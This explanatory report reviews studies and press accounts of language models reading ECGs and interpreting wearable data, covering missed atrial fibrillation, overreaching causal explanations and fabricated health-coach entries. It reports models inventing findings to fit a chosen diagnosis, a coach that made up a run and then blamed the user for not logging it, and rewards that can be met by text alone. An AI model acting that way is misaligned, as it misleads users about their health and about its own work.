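A chatbot's free-form reading of an ECG is harder to score than the output of a watch algorithm, which chooses from a few labels. Researchers give the chatbot ECGs that physicians have already read and compare the answers. Most of these tests use 12-lead hospital recordings instead of watch strips, but they are still informative. If a model misses atrial fibrillation on a clean hospital recording, there is little reason to trust its reading of one from a watch.

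### Six chatbots and 70 hospital ECGs

*Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models in July and August 2025: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The ECGs came from 70 consecutive patients on the heart rhythm ward of the University Medical Center Göttingen. The team erased the ECG machine's own interpretation from each image and asked the models nine questions about each trace. Two physicians answered the same questions independently, agreed 97.3% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

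The last column of this table gives the results of the worst and best of the six models for each finding:

| Finding | ECGs with it | Cases found, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 9 | 0 to 1 |
| Slow conduction from upper to lower chambers (first-degree AV block) | 9 | 0 to 2 |
| Extra beats from the lower chambers | 10 | 0 to 1 |
| Changes suggesting poor blood flow to the heart | 14 | 0 to 3 |
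| Slow electrical recovery (long QTc interval) | 22 | 0 to 10 |
| Abnormal overall direction of the heart's electrical activity (axis) | 12 | 0 to 8 |
| Slow conduction within the lower chambers | 25 | 9 to 21 |

Atrial fibrillation matters most here because it is the main target of wearable heart screening. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 each found one of the nine cases, and the other four models found none. With so few cases, a model that missed all nine could still have a true sensitivity of up to about 30%, but that would be far below the figures for most watch algorithms.

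The models usually erred towards "normal", but ChatGPT-4 reported slow conduction within the lower chambers on 62 of the 70 ECGs. It found 21 of the 25 real cases but also mislabelled 41 of the 45 ECGs without the problem. The direction of the error may depend on how the question is worded. Soubh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engelstein and colleagues in which a version of GPT-4 had to separate normal from abnormal ECGs. It correctly identified every abnormal ECG but only 7% of the normal ones.

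Most of the models reported too few long intervals, so the ward's unusual paper speed probably does not explain their errors. The ward prints its ECGs at 50 millimetres a second, twice the speed that most countries use, and the prompt gave this speed. A model that assumed the usual speed anyway would have measured every interval at double its true length, and should have reported too many long intervals.

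The team also tried to test Grok-4 through the search service Perplexity, but had to discard the results because Perplexity disclosed that a fault had sent some queries to ChatGPT-4 without any notice. Someone who uploads an ECG to such a service may not know which model read it.

### Why 78% accuracy can be worthless

ChatGPT-5 had the highest raw accuracy of the six models, answering 493 of the 630 questions (78.3%) correctly. The correct answer to most questions was "no" or "normal", and a program that ignored the ECG and always gave the most common answer to each question would have got 497 right.

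A model can have higher accuracy than another while detecting fewer cases, as happened with first-degree AV block. ChatGPT-5 answered "no" for all 70 patients, which was right for the 61 without the block and wrong for the nine with it, so its accuracy was 87.1%. ChatGPT-4 detected two of the nine cases but raised four false alarms, so its accuracy was 84.3%.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by giving equal weight to people with and without the condition:

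balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

On this question, ChatGPT-5 had a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. ChatGPT-4's was 57.8%. Across all nine questions, balanced accuracy ranged from 50.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 61.8% for ChatGPT-5. The sample was large enough to show that all six models performed poorly, but too small to rank them reliably. Soubh and colleagues calculate that it could detect only differences in overall accuracy of about 22 percentage points or more.

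Raw accuracy would be even more misleading among people who wear watches. On a rhythm ward, 13% of patients had atrial fibrillation. If only 1% of watch wearers had it, a chatbot that labeled every ECG strip normal would be 99% accurate but miss every case. An accuracy figure for an ECG model therefore means little without the model's sensitivity, or at least the accuracy achieved by always giving the most common answer.

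### Complete-looking reports with wrong content

The Göttingen models had to choose from fixed answers, whereas a chatbot normally writes a full interpretation. *ECG-R1* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing full interpretations of 2,381 ECGs. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, graded the interpretations against a rubric. The general models tested included GPT-5.1 Instant and Gemini 3 Pro, both released in November 2025. The columns below use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column.

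| Model | Type | Diagnosis accuracy | Completeness of analysis | Valid evidence from specific leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | General | 13.40 | 2.41 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | General | 31.48 | 3.03 | 1.92 |
| MedGemma-27B | Medical | 25.23 | 3.20 | 0.81 |
| PULSE | ECG-specialised | 66.13 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| GEM | ECG-specialised | 74.70 | 4.25 | 4.41 |
| ECG-R1 | ECG-specialised | 80.29 | 6.51 | 5.81 |

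GPT-5.1 wrote more complete analyses than PULSE but scored less than half as well on diagnosis, so a reader who judged accuracy by thoroughness would have trusted the wrong model. According to Jin and colleagues, the general models cover the expected items, such as the intervals between beats, in proper clinical language but often describe them incorrectly. General medical training did not help much, since every medical model without ECG specialisation scored below 30 on diagnosis.

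Jin and colleagues attribute language models' errors in reading ECGs to a shortage of good ECG interpretations in the training data. A model can learn the stock phrases of an ECG report much more easily than it can learn which waveforms they describe.

Four cardiologists also rated interpretations of 100 of the ECGs. Factual accuracy averaged 2.83 out of 5 for GPT-5.1 and 4.34 for ECG-R1. The version of GPT-5.1 tested was Instant, and the slower version, which reasons longer before answering, might have done better.

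### Measurements, a fixed protocol and step rewards

ECG-R1 illustrates what it takes to improve these results. Jin and colleagues built it from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model whose standard version scored only 20.03 on diagnosis in the same test.

Conventional signal-processing software first measured every heartbeat in every lead. It recorded the height and length of the waves, the intervals between them and the heart rate, as 14 series of values for each of the 12 leads. Such software can mismeasure a noisy beat, but it doesn't fill gaps with plausible text, as a language model can.

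DeepSeek then turned these measurements into written interpretations. Left to itself, it could have relied on its general knowledge and introduced errors, so the researchers made it follow a protocol from a cardiology textbook. The protocol covers five areas in a fixed order:

1. technical quality, heart rate and rhythm
2. conduction, axis and intervals
3. enlarged chambers and voltage
4. poor blood flow, heart attack and conditions that mimic them
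5. salt imbalances and the QT interval

It supplies numerical thresholds and requires the writer to rule out similar-looking conditions explicitly. A sixth step combines the findings into a diagnosis. Jin and colleagues produced 30,000 of these interpretations and trained the model on them and on a public collection of ECG questions and answers. The finished model receives the ECG as a signal, an image or both, but not the list of measurements, so it has to estimate the values itself.

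The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the score depended only on the final diagnosis, a model could invent all its evidence and still get full marks. Jin and colleagues therefore used three components:

total reward = format + diagnosis match + λ × evidence match

The diagnosis match is the number of labels that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number of different labels across both answers. If the correct answer is atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, and the model gives atrial fibrillation and an enlarged ventricle, the answers share one of three labels, so the match is 1/3. The evidence match is the share of a step's key phrases, such as "absent P waves", that the model mentions in that step, averaged over the six steps. Each step has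 up to three key phrases. The constant λ sets how much the evidence match counts.

The step rewards made little difference. Training on the protocol-based interpretations and the public collection raised diagnosis accuracy to 79.33, and reinforcement learning added less than one point. One reason may be that the evidence match only compares text with text. A model that has learned to write "absent P waves" whenever it writes "atrial fibrillation" gets the reward whether or not it detected their absence in the signal.

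The protocol's contribution is less clear. GEM scored 74.70. Its training text also drew on measured features, but a language model wrote that text without a protocol. GEM also used an older base model, which could account for some of the gap.

A more serious concern is that DeepSeek wrote ECG-R1's training interpretations, chose the key phrases for its rewards and then graded the test, so ECG-R1 may have gained marks simply for writing like its grader. As a check, Jin and colleagues had a second language model, GLM-5, regrade all the outputs. The cardiologists also strongly preferred ECG-R1 to GPT-5.1, so a shared style is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap.

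### Specialised models on unfamiliar ECGs

Specialised models also outperform general ones on several other research collections. *LEAP-LLM* (Agarwal, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for a newer specialised model of the same name and several older ones. On two multiple-choice tests, LEAP-LLM got 87.9% and 90.8% right, and ECG-R1 got 84.5% and 90.4%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general models from 2024, got between 49% and 58%. Random guessing would get about 12%.

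PULSE scored 78.2% and 85.2% on the same two multiple-choice tests, but its results were much less impressive when the Göttingen researchers ran it on their own ECGs in January 2026. Its balanced accuracy was 64.4%, barely above ChatGPT-5's 61.8%, and rose to 69.2% with a shorter prompt. It was clearly better than the general models at detecting atrial fibrillation, with a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the short prompt, though again on only nine cases. Another specialised model, ECG-Instruct-Llama, caught 92.9% of the ECGs with signs of poor blood flow, but it also wrongly flagged about 82% of the others.

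Soubh and colleagues suggest that the type of image affects accuracy. PULSE was trained largely on images that software had drawn from digital signals, whereas the Göttingen images were exported from a hospital machine. Jin and colleagues also used software to draw the images for ECG-R1, so its score of 80.29 could be lower on hospital printouts, and probably lower still on phone photographs of them.

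### CardioBench and the models of early 2026

General models released between February and May 2026 also did badly. *CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, on 13 cardiology tasks built from patient records at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. On the ECG task, the average score was 17.25 out of 100 and the best was 20.15.

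These scores combine the share of required findings a model mentioned with a grade for overall clinical quality. A score of 17 therefore doesn't mean the models read 17% of the ECGs correctly, and it isn't comparable with the Göttingen or ECG-R1 figures.

Comparisons within CardioBench are more useful. The same seven models averaged 86.38 when they had to organise written test reports into a summary, and 75.04 when they had to plan long-term medication. They can evidently apply a good deal of cardiology to written findings, but they do much worse when they have to extract the findings from a trace. For wearable users, this suggests that a chatbot may explain the label "atrial fibrillation" quite well but be unable to tell whether the strip shows it.

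The benchmark's scores call for some caution because the models averaged 17.34% on its five-option ethics questions, which is worse than random guessing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous options or errors in the answer key could be responsible. The ECG task uses a different format and may not have this problem, but the ethics result suggests that a low score doesn't always reflect the models' ability.

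### Finding a feature and reasoning from it

Reading an ECG involves two skills. For example, diagnosing atrial fibrillation requires noticing that the beats are irregular and knowing that this kind of irregularity points to that diagnosis. In March 2026, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues measured these skills separately in *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, calling them perception and deduction.

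The researchers tested perception with an AI agent that splits a model's explanation into individual claims, such as "wide QRS complex", and writes a short program to check each claim against the signal. They first tried this checker on cardiologists' own notes, and it confirmed every finding in 67% of them. When the researchers reversed the descriptions, for example from "wide" to "narrow", the checker wrongly passed only 12%. In 17% of the disagreements that physicians reviewed, the checker was right and not the cardiologist's note.

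To test deduction, the researchers removed the diagnosis from the explanation and searched a database of diagnostic criteria for the entries most similar to the remaining text. If those entries belonged to the correct diagnosis, they counted the reasoning as consistent with accepted medical knowledge. This check does not measure whether the features described in the explanation were present in the ECG.

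The models had different weaknesses. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med, which read the signal through an encoder, did best on perception in questions about rhythm and wave shape. The checker confirmed every finding in 25% to 30% of their explanations. But they often failed to connect a feature with the right disease. In one case, OpenTSLM correctly reported inverted T waves but did not recognise them as a sign of a thickened heart muscle. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were stronger on deduction. Gemini was the more balanced of the two, but the checker fully confirmed only 15% to 16% of its explanations.

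A typical explanation mixes true and false observations, and the reader can't tell from the wording which are which. When Xu and colleagues required only half of the findings to be correct, the pass rate rose to between 70% and 80%.

### Evidence that the diagnosis comes first

Xu and colleagues suspect that some models choose a diagnosis and then make up findings to support it. Their clearest example is an ECG that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified as showing a heart attack. Claude cited "deep QS complexes" and deep Q waves, which are textbook signs of a heart attack but were absent from the recording. It also named the diagnosis before giving any evidence.

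A similar pattern appeared across models and tasks. Scores for deduction correlated with the accuracy of the final diagnosis (0.70), but scores for perception barely did (0.18). If the models were reasoning from what they had found in the signal, those that described it more accurately should also have diagnosed more accurately.

This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The correlation for deduction is partly built in, because a model that names the right disease and lists its usual signs will match the right entries in the database however it reached the answer. A model may also base its diagnosis on real features of the ECG image but leave them out of its explanation, in which case only the stated reasons would be false. Either way, a user who wants to check the answer can't tell from the explanation where the diagnosis came from.

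Information about the patient can also influence how a model reads an ECG. Soubh and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zeljkovic and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy rose from 19% to 45% when it received clinical context with the ECG. Doctors use context too, and it can legitimately help to interpret an ambiguous trace, but it doesn't make the trace itself clearer. If someone tells a chatbot that they are frightened of a heart attack, its interpretation may partly reflect what they said rather than what the ECG shows.

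A more direct test is to change the ECG information a model uses and measure the effect on its answer. Agarwal and colleagues did this with LEAP-LLM. For patients with a heart attack in the lower wall, they replaced the model's information from the leads that face that wall with an average over many patients. The probability that the model assigned to the correct answer fell by 50.5%. Replacing the leads that face the front of the heart reduced it by only 6.8%. For heart attacks in the front wall, replacing the lower-wall leads reduced the probability by 5.5%, and replacing the front leads reduced it by 55.0%. LEAP-LLM's answers depend on the parts of the ECG that a cardiologist would consult, at least for these two diagnoses. The experiment requires access to a model's internal data, so outsiders can't run it on a commercial chatbot.

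### Missing ECGs and random noise

A cruder check, which doesn't require such access, is to ask the model for a report without giving it an ECG. If it writes the same kind of report as it does with one, the report can't have come from the ECG.

In *ECG-LLM*, Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a specialised model they had trained on 679,112 hospital recordings used the ECG it was given. Without an ECG, the model output a request for the trace instead of a diagnosis. When they replaced the ECG with random noise, the model's answers stopped making clinical sense. They conclude that its normal answers depend on the signal and not only on learned language patterns.

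They do not report how many times they ran each check, so it is unclear how reliable the behaviour is. Random noise is also an easier test than a watch strip recorded with a loose contact, which still contains some recognisable heartbeats that a model could use to write a fluent report. The Apple Watch's algorithm can return "inconclusive", but a language model has to identify an unreadable strip without that built-in result. An incoherent answer is worse than a plain statement that it can't tell.

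A model that passes both checks may still use the signal better for some questions than for others. Selivanov and colleagues found that some of ECG-LLM's answers about the structure of the heart were little better than always choosing the most common category. ECG-LLM was 99.2% accurate on whether patients had a significant pulmonary valve leak, but it found only 5% of those who did. Only 0.4% of the patients had the leak, so this is an extreme case of the Göttingen problem.

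### Longer recordings and watch strips

For *Holtercare-Bench*, Xie, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected 788 recordings from portable Holter monitors and tested 13 models on questions about them. The recordings, which are somewhat closer to wearable data, each had three leads and lasted 13 to 24 hours. The general models were mostly small or fast versions from 2025.

| Model | Is a given abnormality present? | Which diagnosis fits best? |
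|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.31% | 48.03% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.17% | 39.76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.63% | 28.35% |

These are raw accuracies on multiple-choice questions. The models were also severely handicapped because they couldn't take in a day of raw signal. The researchers converted the signal into text or video, then cut text that was too long and shortened or sped up the video. A brief episode of abnormal rhythm could be lost before the data reached the model.

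Training on these recordings raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 41.73% to 95.28% on the diagnosis question. The trained model also scored 99.70% when it had to choose the times of abnormal events to the millisecond. A model probably could not read such precise times from shortened or accelerated video, so it may instead have learned patterns in the answer options, which a language model had helped to write. When it had to write a summary report without any options, it scored 40.79 out of 100.

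A 30-second watch strip differs from all of these recordings, and it isn't obvious whether it would be easier or harder to read. The strip has only one lead, so a chatbot should decline questions about the heart's electrical axis or poor blood flow. For questions about rhythm and extra beats, the strip gives a model more beats to compare because it lasts three times as long as a standard hospital ECG. But models have probably been trained on far fewer examples of its layout, and movement adds noise. The Göttingen models also did worst on several of the questions that can be answered from a watch strip, above all whether the person has atrial fibrillation.

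The general models in these tests all date from May 2026 or earlier, so the scores may understate how well the newer models people now use can read ECGs. Higher overall accuracy would not be enough to show that a model reads ECGs safely, since ChatGPT-5 had the best overall accuracy in the Göttingen test but found none of the nine cases of atrial fibrillation.

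## How models turn wearable data into unsupported diagnoses

Researchers can test a model's reading of an ECG against physicians' interpretations of the same trace. Most questions about wearable data have no such reference answer. If a chatbot explains why someone slept badly last Tuesday, usually nobody can confirm the real reason, but researchers can still check whether the explanation goes further than the data. Overreach is a statement that implies more than the available data can support, even if it is not plainly false.

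A factual error is easier to catch than overreach. In the earlier example week, the watch recorded nothing on Thursday or Friday, and the resting heart rate was about eight beats per minute higher at the weekend than before the gap. If a chatbot replied that the rate had peaked on Thursday, the wearer could spot the factual error by looking at the table. It would be overreach for the chatbot to reply that the wearer was fighting off an infection. That might be right, but two late nights or a few drinks could produce the same readings, and the wearer could not tell from the table which was the cause.

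### The Washington Post test

In January 2026, the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler connected ten years of Apple Watch data to the newly launched ChatGPT Health. The data included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. His column, which also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, reports these results:

| Chatbot | Request | Result |
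|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, watch data only | Recommendations and any red flags | Praise for sleep and activity, and advice to tell a doctor about a rise in resting heart rate |
| ChatGPT, watch data only | Simple scores for heart health and longevity | F |
| ChatGPT, with medical records added | An A–F score for heart health over the decade | D |
| ChatGPT, same question repeated | As above | Anything from F to B |
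| Claude, same question repeated | As above | C to B-minus |

When Fowler challenged the F, ChatGPT called it a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data" and offered a more useful score if he connected his medical records. Even with his weight, blood pressure and cholesterol from those records, it still based much of its negative assessment on the watch's estimate of VO2 max, which is often too low. It also emphasised heart-rate variability, which the cardiologist Eric Topol of the Scripps Research Institute considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a grade. Fowler's resting heart rate had jumped whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests a change in the measurement, but ChatGPT treated the data as a clear signal about his health. Claude also didn't question the VO2 max estimate enough, and gave it a D-plus.

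Fowler's doctor rejected the F and said Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test to disprove the grade. Topol called the analysis "baseless" and said the product was not ready to give medical advice. He also pointed out that the same randomness could reassure someone who was ill.

The doctor did order another blood test, which included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease that neither chatbot had mentioned. Fowler counts this omission against the chatbots. MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) asks whether such a low-risk patient needed the test, or whether the doctor ordered it out of caution. If the doctor was being cautious, an unsupported grade may have led to the test.

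OpenAI said it could not reproduce the wide swings. It suggested ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently between conversations, and said it was working on more stable answers before a wider release. Anthropic said variation is inherent in chatbots. Both companies said their products were not designed for clinical assessments. Fowler responded that the chatbots should then have declined to grade him, and they could evidently decline some requests, because both refused to estimate the age he would die.

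Fowler's account is one person's experience with an early version, and he doesn't say in the column how many times he repeated the question. The only checks on the grades are his doctor's and Topol's judgements, since nobody tested his fitness on a treadmill. The swings between grades are stronger evidence of error than the F, because the same data can't justify both an F and a B. They also make it impossible to tell whether the medical records improved the grade, because the rise from F to D is smaller than the variation Fowler got by asking the same question again.

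MedCity News also describes a much better experience. Amy Gleason, an adviser at the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, said her daughter uploaded years of medical records to ChatGPT Health after a clinical trial turned her down because of ulcerative colitis. ChatGPT suggested she had a different form of colitis, which would not exclude her. The article does not report whether the trial's doctors agreed. The two stories are compatible because the daughter's records were mostly written findings, which language models handle better than raw measurements.

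### An audit of 14,922 explanations

We can't tell how common overreach is from one columnist's grades. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built VitalAgent, measured it on a large scale in *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces*. They used three datasets that track US college students' activity, sleep and self-reported mood: StudentLife, GLOBEM and CollegeExperience.

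The researchers first looked for days on which a student's activity, sleep or mood was unusually low for that student:

z = (value that day − the student's recent average) / the student's usual variation

A day counted as unusual if z was −1 or lower. This threshold is lenient because about one day in six would meet it if the values followed a bell curve, so many of these days may have had no particular cause.

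They selected 829 unusual days and asked three models to explain each one: Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano. Each model received three different amounts of data and two different sets of instructions, which gives 829 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 14,922 explanations. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then checked each explanation against 16 yes-or-no items. The overreach score is the share of items present:

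overreach score = number of items marked "yes" / 16

The items cover five forms of overreach. The last column gives the average share of items the judge marked "yes" when the models had the looser instructions, as a range from the lowest dataset to the highest.

| Form | Items | What counts | Marked "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 3 | Naming an unsupported cause, treating a coincidence as a cause, or inventing a mechanism | 30–39% |
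| Confidence | 3 | Overstating certainty, hedging too little, or generalising about the person from a few days | 23–26% |
| Diagnostic inference | 3 | Inferring a condition or state of mind, or making the day sound too serious | 17–22% |
| Missing context | 3 | Ignoring gaps, treating them as normal, or assuming facts that the data lack | 2–4% |
| Timing | 4 | Putting events in the wrong order or on the wrong day, or letting a later event cause an earlier one | About 0% |

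The models mostly described the unusual day correctly, then added a cause, such as stress, fatigue or social withdrawal, that the data could not establish. In one case, a student's mood score fell from 3 to 2 to 1 over three days. GPT-5-nano described the drop accurately but explained it with more certainty than the data supported. The judge marked seven of the 16 items, for a score of 0.438.

With the looser instructions, the mean score was 0.168 in StudentLife, 0.139 in GLOBEM and 0.142 in CollegeExperience, or between two and three items per explanation. The score is the average share of items that each explanation triggered, so a score near 0.15 doesn't mean that 15% of explanations overreached. It also doesn't count separate mistakes, because a single sentence such as "your deadlines stressed you and kept you awake" could trigger several items. The score ignores severity, so a guess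 that someone was tired can add as much as a guess that they were depressed.

In one of the audit's examples, the record for a GLOBEM student listed 25.67 hours of sleep on a day it flagged for poor sleep. No one can sleep that long in a day, so the first thing to suspect is a software error in processing the data. GPT-5-nano instead described the value as unusual for that student and went on to possible explanations.

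### Why more data did not reliably help

The smallest set of data contained only activity, sleep and mood. The next added signals such as phone use and conversation, and the largest added context such as location, class schedules or the academic calendar. If models overreach because they lack information, the scores should have fallen as the data grew. They barely changed in StudentLife (0.170, 0.167 and 0.168), but fell from 0.164 to 0.125 in GLOBEM and from 0.165 to 0.102 in CollegeExperience.

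The scores that fell were Llama's and Qwen's. GPT-5-nano's score was slightly higher with the most data than with the least in all three datasets. Llama's score dropped to 0.016 in two datasets, possibly because a small model given a long block of data tends to list it. A bare list scores zero because the rubric does not measure whether an explanation is useful.

Zhu and colleagues argue that extra context can make an explanation plausible without providing evidence for it. Suppose a student sleeps badly the night before an essay is due. A model without the calendar can only speculate about the cause, but a model with it can attribute the bad night to the essay, which sounds much better founded. Supporting that claim would require evidence that this student usually sleeps badly before deadlines. The audit gave the model three days of data and the student's averages, which can't show this.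 In GLOBEM and CollegeExperience, the calendar was the university's, so it didn't show what the individual student had due.

The same limitation applies when someone connects medical records, a food diary and a calendar to a health app. Each source adds facts, but it also adds possible causes of a bad night's sleep.

### What stricter instructions changed

The stricter instructions told the models to use only the listed data, propose no cause they could not trace to it, acknowledge gaps and separate observations from interpretations. They reduced the mean score by 41.7% in StudentLife, 40.3% in GLOBEM and 36.6% in CollegeExperience. The averages hide large differences between the models:

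| Model | StudentLife | GLOBEM | CollegeExperience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.121 → 0.066 | 0.054 → 0.042 | 0.090 → 0.060 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |

GPT-5-nano accounts for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the total reduction. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the instructions worked best where the initial score was high. This is only part of the explanation, because Qwen started higher than Llama in every dataset but improved by a smaller percentage. The models probably also differ in how well they follow a long list of rules. With more data, Llama's score sometimes rose under the stricter instructions, for example from 0.023 to 0.038 in GLOBEM, but the changes were small and the scores stayed very low.

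Some explanations followed the wording of the instructions but still went beyond the data. One student had hardly moved all day and had slept for nearly 14 hours. Under the stricter instructions, Llama replied that it could not conclusively determine the reason, then offered interpretations that the data did not support, and the judge marked five items. The instructions recommended phrases such as "may suggest", but a model can add "may" to a claim about stress without any evidence of stress.

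One can reasonably object to scoring such answers as failures, since the prompt asked what might have contributed to the day, and a friend who suggested stress would not be doing anything wrong. Unlike a friend's guess, though, the model's appears alongside charts of the person's own data, which can make it look like a finding. The audit did not test whether readers would take it that way.

### Limits of the audit

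The three models are small, and the large models behind the main health chatbots may behave differently. All the participants were students, and much of the data came from phones instead of watches or rings. The inferences were mostly about stress, mood and routine, so the scores don't measure how often a chatbot would wrongly suggest heart disease.

Even the looser instructions included reminders to flag weak evidence and avoid unwarranted certainty about causes. Few people would add such reminders to a question about their sleep, though an app's developer might. The scores could therefore be too low for a chatbot that isn't given these reminders.

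Using a language model as judge adds more uncertainty. Two of the researchers independently scored 100 explanations and agreed 75.0% of the time on whether an explanation contained any overreach. They agreed on 86.3% of individual items, but most items are absent from most explanations, so two people who each marked 15% of items at random would still agree on about 75% of them. This check compared the researchers only with each other, so it doesn't show how well Claude agreed with either of them. The judge could also see which instructions had produced each explanation, which may have biased it toward scoring explanations produced under the stricter instructions more leniently.

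### Omission and urgency in health summaries

A summary can also mislead by leaving out something important or using the wrong tone. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber, 2026) tested for both problems. The researchers used software to generate 500 semi-synthetic one-day records of menstrual health, with entries such as cycle phase, sleep, heart rate, temperature and symptoms. The software based the records on known relationships in the body, then hid some entries to imitate people who track very little. No clinician checked whether the records were realistic.

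GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-4-mini summarised every record in three ways, producing 4,500 summaries. The ranges below run from the lowest result among the three models to the highest.

| Measure | No special instructions | Instructions to stay within the record | Instructions plus plain-language definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims without support | 19–27% | 17–21% | 15–22% |
| Important entries left out | 18–26% | 15–27% | 13–29% |
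| Summaries naming an unsupported disease | 0–0.4% | 0% | 0–0.6% |
| Alarming tone (0 to 1) | 0.17–0.25 | 0.23–0.27 | 0.18–0.20 |

GPT-4o left out 21.9% of the important entries without special instructions and 13.0% with the instructions and definitions, while Phi-4-mini's omission rate rose slightly, from 26.4% to 28.6%. The software counted an entry as missing unless the summary clearly stated it, so a vague phrase could count as an omission. Ayadi and colleagues think this partly explains Phi-4-mini's result, because that model wrote more general explanation and fewer specific values.

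The instructions made the tone more alarming in all three models, and adding definitions made it less alarming. But the tone scores, which a language model assigned, did not account for whether the record justified the tone. A higher score therefore isn't evidence of misplaced urgency, and a response with a low score could still be falsely reassuring, such as by calling an ambiguous drop in heart-rate variability "completely normal". Measuring misplaced urgency would require a clinician to decide how urgent each record was.

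The count of unsupported diseases was near zero only after the researchers excluded pregnancy and ectopic pregnancy. The original count was much higher, but manual inspection showed that nearly all the cases were mentions of these two terms in explanations of fertility. Excluding them was reasonable for these summaries, but the corrected count would miss a real error like the one in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*. No one checked the automatic measures against a clinician's judgement.

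### Complaints about Google's Health Coach

Users of Google's Health Coach have reported factual errors and overreach. A reviewer at the technology site 9to5Google found that the coach correctly described a night's sleep and a recent workout but also referred to a five-mile run that never happened, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI-powered Health Coach is doing exactly what you feared it would* (2026). When the reviewer objected, the coach replied that it had made up the run but suggested that the reviewer might have failed to record it.

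TechRadar's *Fitbit’s Gemini AI coach is giving users ‘unhinged’ fitness advice* describes an error that began with a gap in the data. The journalist Matt Evans left his Fitbit off for a day, so it logged no steps or workouts. The coach inferred from the lack of logged activity that he had rested, and told him he had taken a "full recovery day with minimal movement". In another case, a user took the device off for a couple of hours and the app recorded sleep, according to TechRadar's *‘Nonstop lies from the AI’*.

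Errors about missing data were rare in the audit, at 2% to 4% of the relevant items. This may be because Zhu and colleagues gave the models a summary of the gaps and a reminder that missing data is not evidence that nothing happened. If an app stores a day when the device wasn't worn as zero steps and adds no such note, the model is unlikely to detect the gap.

Users have also complained that the app invented workout statistics, logged laundry as swimming, and suggested that a user leave the dog at home to walk faster. TechRadar quoted a user who said the app changed their workouts and data imported from other systems. Some of these faults may not come from the language model. Trackers have long used separate software to guess the type of exercise from movement, and that software could mistake folding laundry for swimming.

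These complaints, mostly from Reddit, can't show how often the coach makes mistakes. People rarely post about a correct summary, and nobody outside Google knows how many summaries the coach writes. Google had not answered TechRadar's questions when the August article appeared. That month, Bhatia wrote that the app had improved a lot in two months.

### Questions that demand a verdict

Some requests make it hard for a model to give a limited answer. ChatGPT gave Fowler mild advice when he asked for recommendations, but gave him an F when he asked for scores based on the same data. An A–F scale has no grade for data that can't support one, and there is no agreed medical definition of an F for heart health, so the model had to invent a standard. MedCity News quotes a version of the request that also asked for component scores, which would have required a grade for each unreliable metric.

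The two larger studies fit this explanation. Zhu and colleagues asked models why a day was unusual, and the judge marked 17% to 22% of the diagnostic items. Ayadi and colleagues asked only for a summary, and at most 0.6% of the summaries named an unsupported disease. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and data. Zhu and colleagues also counted inferences about states of mind, whereas Ayadi and colleagues searched for names of diseases. A proper test would ask the same model both to explain an unusual day and to summarize the data, using the same records.

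A "health age" is another verdict of this kind. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) asked language models to estimate one directly from summaries of wearable data. The estimates correlated with established measures of health at only 0.11 to 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. A fixed formula based on heart rate, sleep and activity reached 0.51 with a heart-health score and 0.36 with a measure of metabolic risk. The comparison favours the formula, because the team designed it and the heart-health score covers some of the same habits. But a formula at least gives the same answer each time, and a user can find out which inputs produced it.

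### Rewards for complete answers

Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and produce answers that people rate highly. This could encourage unsupported diagnoses if people rate a full explanation higher than an admission that the data are inconclusive. There is less evidence for this cause. Ayadi and colleagues cite earlier medical tests in which training a model to follow instructions sometimes increased the amount it made up, but those tests measured fabrication in general and did not involve wearable data.

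In the audit, Qwen and GPT-5-nano tended to write fuller stories than Llama, and they also overreached more. Zhu and colleagues note that a fuller story can be easier to read but gives the model more chances to exceed the evidence. The result is only an indirect clue about the effect of rewards, because the models differ in size and design as well as training.

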